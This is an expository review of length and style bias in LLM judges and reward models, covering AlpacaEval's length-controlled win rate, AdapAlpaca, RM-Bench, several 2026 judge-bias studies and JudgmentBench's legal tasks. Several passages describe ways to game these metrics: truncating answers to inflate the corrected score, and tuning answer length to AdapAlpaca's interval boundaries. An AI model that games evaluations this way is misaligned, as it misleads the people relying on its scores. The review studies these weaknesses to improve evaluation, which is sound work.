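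AlpacaEval's creators did nothing about the judge's preference for longer answers, because the data they analysed showed a similar preference among people. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), this became a problem once AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, where model developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't work on people.

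Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, behind Mixtral 8x7B at 18.3%, but it scored 24.4% when asked for detail.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

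The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of what a model would score if its answers were as long as the reference answers. To calculate it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns any number t into a probability. For a tested model m, a reference model b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that m wins is

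logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ].

The first term is the general difference between the two models. In the second, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the reference, σ is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Tanh is nearly proportional to its input for small values but levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra characters have more effect than the next few hundred. In the third term, γₓ is higher for instructions that the reference model handles badly, and the ψ values let this effect vary between models.

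The length-controlled win rate leaves out the second term:

100 × average over x of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ].

Suppose a model has θₘ − θ_b = −0.6, φ = 0.9 and ψₘ − ψ_b = 0.5, and σ is 600 characters. Its answer is 600 characters longer than the reference on an instruction with γ = 1, and 300 characters longer on one with γ = −1.

| | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
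| Model term | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Length term | 0.9 × tanh(1) = 0.69 | 0.9 × tanh(0.5) = 0.42 |
| Instruction term | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 64.2% | 33.5% |
| The same without the length term | 47.5% | 25.0% |

On these two instructions, the model's expected win rate is 48.9%, almost level with the reference. Its length-controlled win rate is 36.2%.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of older ones. The formula also keeps two useful properties of the raw win rate. The reference scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

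### What the adjustment changed

The table shows how far the win rates moved when the same models gave concise and then detailed answers.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise and detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise and detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 30.3% |
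| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 22.0% |

Dubois and colleagues summarise this as a fall in gameability from about 25% to 10%, where gameability is the normalised standard deviation of a model's win rates across the prompts. The improvement is uneven. The gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2 for GPT-4 from June 2023, and it grew from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the fall in gameability comes from these models' higher average win rates, not from smaller gaps. The remaining gaps aren't necessarily a fault, since a very short answer may leave out something useful.

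The adjustment changed the leaderboard considerably. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, had a raw win rate of 15.8%, while a small model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, had 34.9%. After the adjustment, both scored about 30%, and GPT-4 moved up 20 places. Dubois and colleagues think some open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

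They checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this improvement is 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, reported a correlation of only 0.91 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on 20 top models, about the same as for MT-Bench. This is consistent with the earlier result, because top models are closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

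Agreement with the Arena is also limited evidence of quality because, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, surface features may influence its voters too.

### Gaming the correction

A developer could try to exploit the adjustment by cutting almost every answer to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the reference and about as long. The regression would attribute the short answers' losses to their length and predict that the model would win far more often at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They so added a small penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

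The trick wouldn't have helped GPT-4, because its four unaltered versions on the leaderboard scored 30.2% or more. But it shows that the correction can give a model a lot of credit for answers it never wrote.

They also tested a simpler method, which takes the win rate on prompts where the tested model's answer is longer than the reference and the win rate on prompts where it is shorter, then averages the two. This is much like the separate scoring suggested for JudgeSense. In AlpacaEval it failed badly, raising the score of the truncated answers by 40.8 points. Presumably the few intact answers made up most of the "longer" group, which counts for half the score however small it is. A judge benchmark doesn't have this problem because its designers choose the answers, so the judge being tested can't change their lengths.

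*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that outputs with no relevant content can also get high length-controlled win rates, so the score could still be gamed after adjusting for length.

### The metric in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate, mostly to test new training methods. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as a leading benchmark and uses the length-controlled figure because it correlates with the Arena. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports it next to the raw win rate.

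The original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, is no longer available through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives its shutdown date as March 26, 2026. Some researchers had already replaced it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, used GPT-4.1 as judge, partly because this cut the cost by about 90%.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) used GPT-4o and warns that its scores aren't comparable with the public leaderboard. It also notes that the correlation of 0.98 applies only to the original judge and reference. OpenAI plans to shut down both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

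The same paper warns that AlpacaEval's software understates the uncertainty in length-controlled win rates. The software reported a standard error of up to 1.9 points for the paper's raw win rates, but at most 0.26 points for the length-controlled ones. The second figure covers only the fit of the regression and leaves out the uncertainty from using a sample of 805 instructions, so anyone who relied on it would treat many chance differences as real.

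The AlpacaEval leaderboard is out of date, with its last official update in December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?* by the software company Klu. Tatsu Lab, which maintains the benchmark, cautions in its documentation, *alpaca eval*, that the instructions may not represent advanced uses and that judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

### Desirability and information mass

AdapAlpaca came out of an attempt to explain why judges prefer longer answers. Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer, which depends on things like consistency and toxicity but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. They assume that

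quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

This is better read as a hypothesis than as a formula for calculating quality. It adds a probability to an entropy with no stated weight for either, and the experiments measure only the entropy.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 Turbo answered the AlpacaEval instructions with prompts meant to change desirability while keeping entropy about the same. Prompts for biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic answers lowered the win rate well below 50%, as did a prompt for long answers full of unrelated details. A prompt for logical answers raised the win rate. Hu and colleagues also repeated each ordinary answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and the judge preferred the original.

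That last result suggests that length alone isn't enough to make the judge prefer an answer. But repetition is an obvious defect, so we can't infer much from this result about padding that looks like content.

The second experiment varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The win rate rose with entropy, from 16.0% for concise answers to 65.8% for detailed ones. The prompts gave no instruction about desirability, but that doesn't keep desirability constant. A request for detail may also lead a model to explain its reasoning or deal with exceptions, which could make the answer more acceptable as well as longer.

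A prompt that combined the two by asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 50% to 70.2%.

### Reference answers in five lengths

AdapAlpaca keeps AlpacaEval's instructions and judge but replaces its single set of reference answers with five sets. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one set for each 200-word interval, from 0–200 up to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each of the tested model's answers with the reference from the same interval, so it compares a 300-word answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words.

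Hu and colleagues used this to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO often makes answers longer, so some of the apparent improvement may come from length. They tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO.

| Model size | Average length | Raw AlpacaEval win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain on each |
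|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 204 to 283 words | 3.6% to 8.3% | 5.8% to 9.0% | 4.7 and 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 193 to 277 words | 4.4% to 10.8% | 8.1% to 13.2% | 6.5 and 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 184 to 267 words | 7.3% to 15.7% | 10.9% to 17.9% | 8.3 and 7.0 points |

With references matched for length, the gain was a sixth to a third smaller. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO improves the answers, but that length exaggerates the improvement.

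The reduction looks larger when measured in odds. DPO multiplied the models' odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 against the original references and by 1.6 to 1.8 against the matched ones. This is because matching helped the untrained models, which wrote the shortest answers, more than the trained ones.

The evidence for any one size is weak. A win rate of 8% on 805 instructions has a standard error of about one point, and the gains shrank by only about 1.4 to 1.5 points. The gains shrank at all three sizes, but these results are not independent because they share the same instructions, references and judge.

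### Checking both methods against people

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the original and the matched references.

| Answers requested | Raw win rate | People, original references | Length-controlled win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate | People, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
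| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

AdapAlpaca's win rate was within about a point of the human votes on matched references, while the length-controlled win rate was 7 to 24 points away from the human votes on the original references. Hu and colleagues take the larger gap as evidence of an inherent flaw in the length-controlled win rate.

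This comparison is an unfair test of the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal length, because people voted on answers of unequal length. The votes on length-matched references are a better test, and the length-controlled figures are closer to those votes, with gaps of 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

Hu and colleagues repeated the study with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Across all nine comparisons, the average gap was 13.6 points with the original references and 8.3 with the matched ones. Most of the remaining gap comes from the concise answers of Llama and Qwen. These answers had length-controlled win rates of 25.7% and 31.0%, but people preferred them to matched references only 7.2% and 8.6% of the time. Either the regression raised their scores far too much, or the matched references were still noticeably longer.

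The choice of method can change the conclusion. In the last row of the table, the combined prompt improved GPT-4 Turbo's answers according to AdapAlpaca and the people, but not according to the length-controlled win rate.

### Regression against matching

Regression uses all 805 comparisons, but it assumes that length affects every verdict through the same curve. It also works poorly if a model's answers are nearly always longer than the reference. Suppose they are 1,200 characters longer on average, with a standard deviation of 200. Then d / σ is around 6 and tanh(d / σ) is almost 1 for nearly every instruction, so the length term is nearly constant.

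In that case we can't tell from the verdicts whether the model wins because it is better or because its answers are longer. A model term of −0.6 with φ = 0.9 predicts the same verdicts as a model term of 0.3 with φ = 0. Without the instruction term, the length-controlled win rate is 35.4% for the first and 57.4% for the second. The penalty on φ, which is meant to prevent cheating, favours the second, so it would largely determine the score.

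The scores of AdapAlpaca's own reference sets show signs of this instability. Hu and colleagues treated the five sets as answers from five models and scored them against the original references, which average 364 words.

| Average length of the answers | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
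| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The same model wrote all five sets of answers, and for the first four the adjustment removes most of the effect of length. For the longest answers, the raw win rate falls by only 4 points, but the length-controlled win rate falls by 18. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall in the raw win rate to very long answers losing desirability, but that doesn't easily explain such a large fall in the length-controlled rate. More likely, too few answers were close to the reference in length for a reliable estimate.

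Matching the reference's length avoids the need to fit a curve, but AdapAlpaca's length intervals are wide, so a 60-word answer may be compared with a 180-word reference. Small differences in length near the edge of an interval can also change the reference substantially. A 199-word answer is compared with a reference from the set that averages 146 words, while a 201-word answer is compared with one from the set that averages 355. A developer could exploit this by training a model to stop just below 200 words, where its answers would usually be longer than the references.

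AdapAlpaca also compares different models with different reference answers. In the table, the judge rates the shortest references far below the original ones, so a model that writes short answers is compared with weaker references. Two models may therefore get the same AdapAlpaca score against answers of quite different quality. Hu and colleagues note that writing to a set length may alter the quality of a reference.

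Another way to match lengths is to keep the original references and use only the instructions where the two answers are already close in length. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did this for six model comparisons on AlpacaEval, keeping only answers within 25% of the reference's length. Ayyagari also applied a logistic adjustment similar to the one Dubois and colleagues used. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

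In three of the six comparisons, all three judges preferred the same model under the raw win rate and both adjustments. In one of these, Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B also wrote longer answers, but length can't easily explain its lead, which remained after both adjustments.

Other results depended on the method. Claude Haiku ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above Gemini 2.5 Flash on the matched instructions, but the logistic adjustment put Flash ahead, 86.3% to 85.4%. In the raw results, all three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter, but on the matched instructions, Gemini and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus first.

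That reversal isn't conclusive either, because the two models' scores come from different and untypical instructions. Claude Opus's answers averaged 1,471 characters, Qwen's 2,577 and the reference's about 2,050, so on average Claude Opus's answers were too short to fall within the 25% limit and Qwen's were too long. The matched set for Claude Opus therefore contains the instructions where its answers were unusually long compared with the reference, and the set for Qwen contains those where Qwen's answers were unusually short.

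When regression and matching agree, the result probably doesn't depend on length. When they disagree, neither is reliable enough on its own, so it makes sense to report both, along with the raw win rate and the average answer length.

### Equal length and usefulness

Neither method measures which answer serves the user better. Suppose someone asks which documents a visa application requires. One model lists all eight in 200 words, and the reference lists four in 100 words. The first answer is more useful because its extra words cover the other four documents. Regression removes the part of its advantage that is usually associated with length, whether or not the extra words are useful. Matching compares it with a longer reference, and if that reference also lists all eight documents, the advantage disappears.

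Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable way for a model to influence the verdict. That is reasonable when the extra length is padding, but if longer answers contain more information, as Hu and colleagues found, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for that information. In some work, such as legal analysis, length and information may be impossible to separate. In Hu and colleagues' study, people's votes on answers of unequal length were much closer to the raw win rate than to the length-controlled one.

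Either correction can help researchers check whether a training method does more than lengthen the answers. But people who use a chat model get its answers at the length it actually writes them, so a comparison at equal length may favour the wrong model for someone choosing which one to use.

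## Tests that vary length on purpose: RM-Bench and the judges of 2026

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies answer length on purpose to test what a judge does when lengths differ, which comparisons at equal length don't show. The benchmark has short and long versions of each correct and each incorrect answer, so reward models have to compare short correct answers with long incorrect ones, and long correct answers with short incorrect ones.

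### How RM-Bench makes its answers

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. For 529 mathematics and 228 programming questions, GPT-4o wrote several answers, and the researchers paired one that passed an automatic check with one that failed. One incorrect program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14 when the task asks for 15. For 129 chat prompts, the researchers showed GPT-4o 23 examples of inserted factual errors, then had it insert an error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. For the other 441 prompts, which are about safety, they paired a refusal with a harmful answer, or a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal.

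GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and formatted with Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had it remove the formatting to get a plain version, then summarise that to get a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three incorrect answers, which make nine comparisons.

One of the chat prompts asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct answers say that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect ones say entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a one-sentence correct answer a score of 4.48 and the same sentence with the wrong word 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect sentence's score to 4.66, a gain of 0.19, compared with the 0.01 difference between the right and wrong word.

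### Reading the nine comparisons

A hypothetical reward model gives a concise incorrect answer 3.0 points. It adds 0.4 if the answer is correct, 1.0 if it is detailed and another 0.5 if it is also formatted. The table shows which comparisons the model gets right, with its scores in brackets.

| | Concise, incorrect (3.0) | Detailed, incorrect (4.0) | Formatted, incorrect (4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
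| Concise, correct (3.4) | Normal: right | Hard: wrong | Hard: wrong |
| Detailed, correct (4.4) | Easy: right | Normal: right | Hard: wrong |
| Formatted, correct (4.9) | Easy: right | Easy: right | Normal: right |

Normal accuracy covers the three comparisons between answers in the same style. Easy accuracy covers comparisons where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers those where the incorrect answer does. *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on training reward models, describes the benchmark the same way.

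This reward model scores 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones. It would score 100% on a benchmark that only compared answers of the same style, because the style bonus cancels out, however large it is. In a hard comparison, the correct answer wins only if correctness adds more to the score than the style difference does.

LitBench and JudgeSense also contain both pairs where the longer answer is preferred and pairs where the shorter one is, but the two groups use different answers, so one may be harder than the other. In RM-Bench, the easy and hard comparisons use the same prompts and mostly the same errors.

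The answers in the normal comparisons aren't perfectly matched in length. In chat, the detailed correct answers average 351 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones 406, so a reward model that favours length would probably lose some normal accuracy there too. In mathematics, correct and incorrect answers in the same style have almost the same average length.

### Scores from 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These four show how different the results can be:

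| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork had the highest average. It was right on 74.7% of the normal comparisons, so it clearly wasn't guessing, although *RM-Bench* describes its hard accuracy of 46.6% as worse than random guessing. If a more elaborate style never lowers an answer's score, Skywork's results fall into three groups. It was right on 46.6% of comparisons even when style favoured the wrong answer, and wrong on 11% even when style favoured the right one. In the remaining 42.4%, the verdict depended on style, and Skywork got about two thirds of these right when the styles were equal. The split is approximate because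 the easy, normal and hard figures average over different combinations of styles.

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM did 56 points better on easy comparisons than on hard ones, while SOLAR did 12 points worse on the easy ones. A balanced benchmark that published only the average would make them look equally good. Training a chat model with BTRM would probably produce much longer and more heavily formatted answers than training it with SOLAR.

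Skywork's hard accuracy was lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and programming (30.7%). Large length differences can't explain the programming result, because a detailed incorrect program is on average only 24% longer than a concise correct one, compared with about ten times longer in chat. Skywork's average accuracy in programming was only 54.5%. More likely, its scores barely reflected the errors, so even a small preference for style decided the verdict.

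Scoring length separately doesn't necessarily help. Nemotron gives each answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity, but its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and programming.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether hard accuracy predicts how chat models turn out. They compared four reward models trained on different preference data, and the chat models trained with them. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced chat models whose scores depended less on style. Across tests of mathematics, programming and safety, the correlation between reward-model accuracy and chat-model performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, though the higher figure isn't quite significant (p = 0.07). They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for programming, where they expected answers to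 have similar styles, a reasonable choice that makes the correlation less convincing.

These are all scores of 2024 models, so they show what the benchmark can detect and not how good reward models are now.

### Long and short reasoning about images

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to questions about images. Its benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has 3,712 pairs, 1,610 of which test length bias. Four models answered the questions, some with brief reasoning and some with long, explicit reasoning. The researchers paired short correct answers with long incorrect ones, and long correct answers with short incorrect ones.

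These answers are probably more natural than RM-Bench's, because the models wrote them at those lengths instead of shortening a longer text. But the two directions may use different questions. A question that a model gets right with brief reasoning and wrong with long reasoning may be unusual in other ways, so a difference in accuracy between the directions could come from the questions as well as from length.

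M-JudgeBench also has pairs in which the correct answer is only a line such as "Final Answer: X" and the incorrect one is long reasoning by a strong model. Chen and colleagues used these pairs for questions that every model had answered incorrectly. A judge that picks the long answer may favour length, or it may be unable to solve a question that several strong models also got wrong.

In these pairs, the better answer is always the shorter one. If the benchmark had equal numbers of the three kinds of pair, a judge that always chose the shorter answer would score 67%, and one that always chose the longer answer 33%, so overall accuracy would reward a preference for short answers. Reporting a separate score for each kind of pair would avoid this.

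Chen and colleagues report length bias in small open models, including some trained as judges, and say that more capable commercial models such as the GPT series have similar weaknesses. They also built training data by combining short and long reasoning with correct and incorrect results in all four ways. Adding 13,000 pairs from this data to about 142,000 ordinary ones improved their judges on M-JudgeBench and on existing benchmarks.

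### Three measurements of length bias in 2026

Three studies from 2026 measured length bias directly, with very different results. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench. For each judge, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The researchers conclude that length bias is much smaller than it was in 2023.

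Sadman Kabir Soumik (2026) tested five judges in a paper called *Judging the Judges*, the same title as the study of position bias mentioned earlier. The test has 50 pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The expected verdict is always a tie, and the score is

share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter answer.

Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, a score near zero has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no bias, while those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not.

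A reader could reasonably prefer the shorter answer when more than half of the longer one is padding, so a tie isn't obviously the right verdict, and a slightly negative score may be a sign of good judgment. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a version cut short. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude and GPT-4o don't simply favour brevity.

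Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared judges with people. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and annotators chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges did the same, seeing each pair in both orders. On average, the judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people favoured it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured it more often than people did.

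The gap between judges and people depends on how much the answers differ in length. For overall quality, both favoured the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. A test using only answers of similar length would have missed this gap. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that content also varies with length in these pairs, so the 9.1 points may not be due to length alone.

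### Differences between languages

The gap between judges and people also varies by language. Three small judges often replied without a usable verdict, so the last column leaves them out.

| Language | People favour the longer answer | Judges favour the longer answer | Difference without the three small judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +10.8 points |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +10.7 |
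| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +9.7 |
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +8.2 |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +5.2 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | +0.5 |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | +0.4 |

The judges favoured longer answers most often in Hindi, but the Hindi annotators did so even more often. By this definition, the judges have almost no length bias in Hindi.

Some of these differences probably come from the annotators rather than the languages. Fifteen people annotated the seven languages, and one person labelled each pair before a review. For overall quality, they chose ties in 2% of the Hindi verdicts and 33.5% of the Urdu ones.

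If a tie counts as half a vote for each answer, frequent ties move the human figure closer to 50%. For overall quality, people favoured the longer answer in 86.7% of Hindi comparisons and 68.5% of Urdu ones. Without the ties, those figures would be about 87% and 78%, narrowing the gap from 18 points to about 10. The other languages also have only 19 or 20 instructions each, compared with 125 in English, and the English answers come from older models. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that the differences can't be attributed to language alone.

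### How far the definitions explain the disagreement

Three judges appear in all three studies:

| Judge | Correlation on MT-Bench | Score on padded answers | PRIMEAPE, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +6.6 |

It helps to convert the results to the share of comparisons in which a judge favours the longer answer, counting ties as half. Soumik's score b corresponds to a share of (1 + b) / 2, which is 72% for Llama and 44% for Claude. For the correlation r, suppose that length differences follow a normal distribution and that the judge picks the longer answer with the same probability p whatever the difference. Then

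r ≈ 0.8 × (2p − 1).

The highest correlation on MT-Bench, 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini, corresponds to a share of just under 51%, so the disagreement isn't explained by correlations looking small next to percentages.

The studies also use different baselines. The two answers in each of Soumik's pairs are supposed to be equally good, so an unbiased judge should have a share of 50%. In PRIMEAPE, the baseline is people's choices, and one answer is often better. Gemini can therefore strongly favour padding and still stay close to people's choices on ordinary pairs, where it can judge by real differences in quality.

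PRIMEAPE's ties support this explanation. When people declared a tie but a judge chose a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. On Soumik's scale that would be about +0.37, close to the scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Soumik's score also counts the judges' own ties. Still, the two studies agree fairly well once the comparison is limited to answers of similar quality.

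The MT-Bench result is harder to explain. Norman and colleagues don't subtract the human preference for length, so their measure should give higher values than one that subtracts it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that people favoured the longer answer in about 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons. By the formula above, a judge that agreed perfectly with those people would have a correlation of about 0.32, even if it paid no attention to length.

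Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human verdict on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties. Even if it had chosen the shorter answer in every disagreement, it would still have favoured the longer answer in 54% of all these comparisons. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, far above the reported 0.0035. The calculation is rough, because a judge's preference may vary with the size of the length difference. But all 21 judges agreed with people on at least 78% of these comparisons, and it is unlikely that they chose the shorter answer in nearly all their disagreements.

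The cause may be an error in the calculation. Judges saw each pair in both orders. If the program reversed the verdict for the second order but not the length difference, the two orders would cancel out, and even a judge that always picked the longer answer would have a correlation of zero. Whatever the cause, the MT-Bench figures are weak evidence that length bias has disappeared, especially since two of the three judges in the table clearly favoured padded answers.

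### Cues that remain at equal length

RM-Bench's comparisons between plain and formatted answers vary length as well as formatting. Among the correct answers, formatting adds 6% to the average length in programming, 21% in chat, 44% in mathematics and 124% in safety, so only the programming comparisons come close to separating formatting from length. Some of the added length is extra content. For example, the formatted correct answer about Schrödinger's cat describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the Geiger counter, which the plain version leaves out.

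Soumik tested formatting with pairs that have the same content, one version in Markdown and the other in plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the plain one, averaged over both orders of presentation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Four of the five judges favoured formatting more than padding, and Llama's two scores are about the same.

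Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be justified. To check this, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but the difference is large for most of the judges.

The preference for formatting may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 seems to penalise padding but still favours longer answers in PRIMEAPE more than people do. If longer answers tend to have more headings and lists, a judge that favours formatting will often choose the longer answer. Matching the lengths would not remove the preference for formatting.

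Some cues favour shorter answers. Liu and colleagues found that one reward model strongly preferred programming answers that contained code with no explanation. A length control could hide this preference too, and RM-Bench doesn't test for it.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more often a judge chose such answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. Nine of the twelve combinations they tested showed a preference of 5 to 11 points.

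Length may account for some of these results. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points, but those answers were also the longest on average in all six languages where it judged them. Its length bias was the strongest of the twelve judges, at 11.3 points above people's, while the six unrelated judges averaged about 3.

The same explanation doesn't work for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. Those answers were the shortest, or within a few words of the shortest, in every language tested. This preference would probably remain under any control for length, though it can't affect pairs like JudgeBench's, where the same model wrote both answers.

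## When longer answers may be better: the legal work in JudgmentBench

Removing length as a factor is harder to justify in professional work. A legal memo that covers every relevant clause is usually longer than one that covers half of them. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, allowed better answers to be longer and later measured how much of its main result depended on length.

### Legal work at three levels

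JudgmentBench tests whether pairwise comparison or rubric scoring better recovers a known order of quality. In rubric scoring, a lawyer reads one answer at a time and adds or deducts points according to a list of criteria.

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen are transactional tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and 14 are litigation tasks, such as listing the harms a witness alleged in a deposition.

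Legal work of this kind has no answer key, so JudgmentBench creates a quality ranking by requesting answers at three levels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The gold label is the level requested, whether or not the answer reached it.

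The annotators were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either compared all three pairs or scored all three answers. The lawyers couldn't declare ties.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs ordered as intended | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
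| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The researchers conclude that comparisons recover quality much better than rubrics do, in less than half the time.

The rank correlation pools many lawyers' verdicts on each task, so it makes the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If each verdict had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. Russell Yang, who presented the work in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), points out that enough annotators would produce a correlation close to 1 even if they were right only 51% of the time. Pooling would amplify a slight preference for longer answers in the same way.

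### A word count does better than the lawyers

Picking the longer answer matches the intended order in 99.3% of the 1,530 comparisons. In all 30 tasks, the excellent answers were the longest on average and the intermediate ones the shortest, so ranking the three levels by average word count would give a rank correlation of 1 with the intended order. In a typical task, the excellent answers were about twice as long as the intermediate ones and 1.4 times as long as the good ones.

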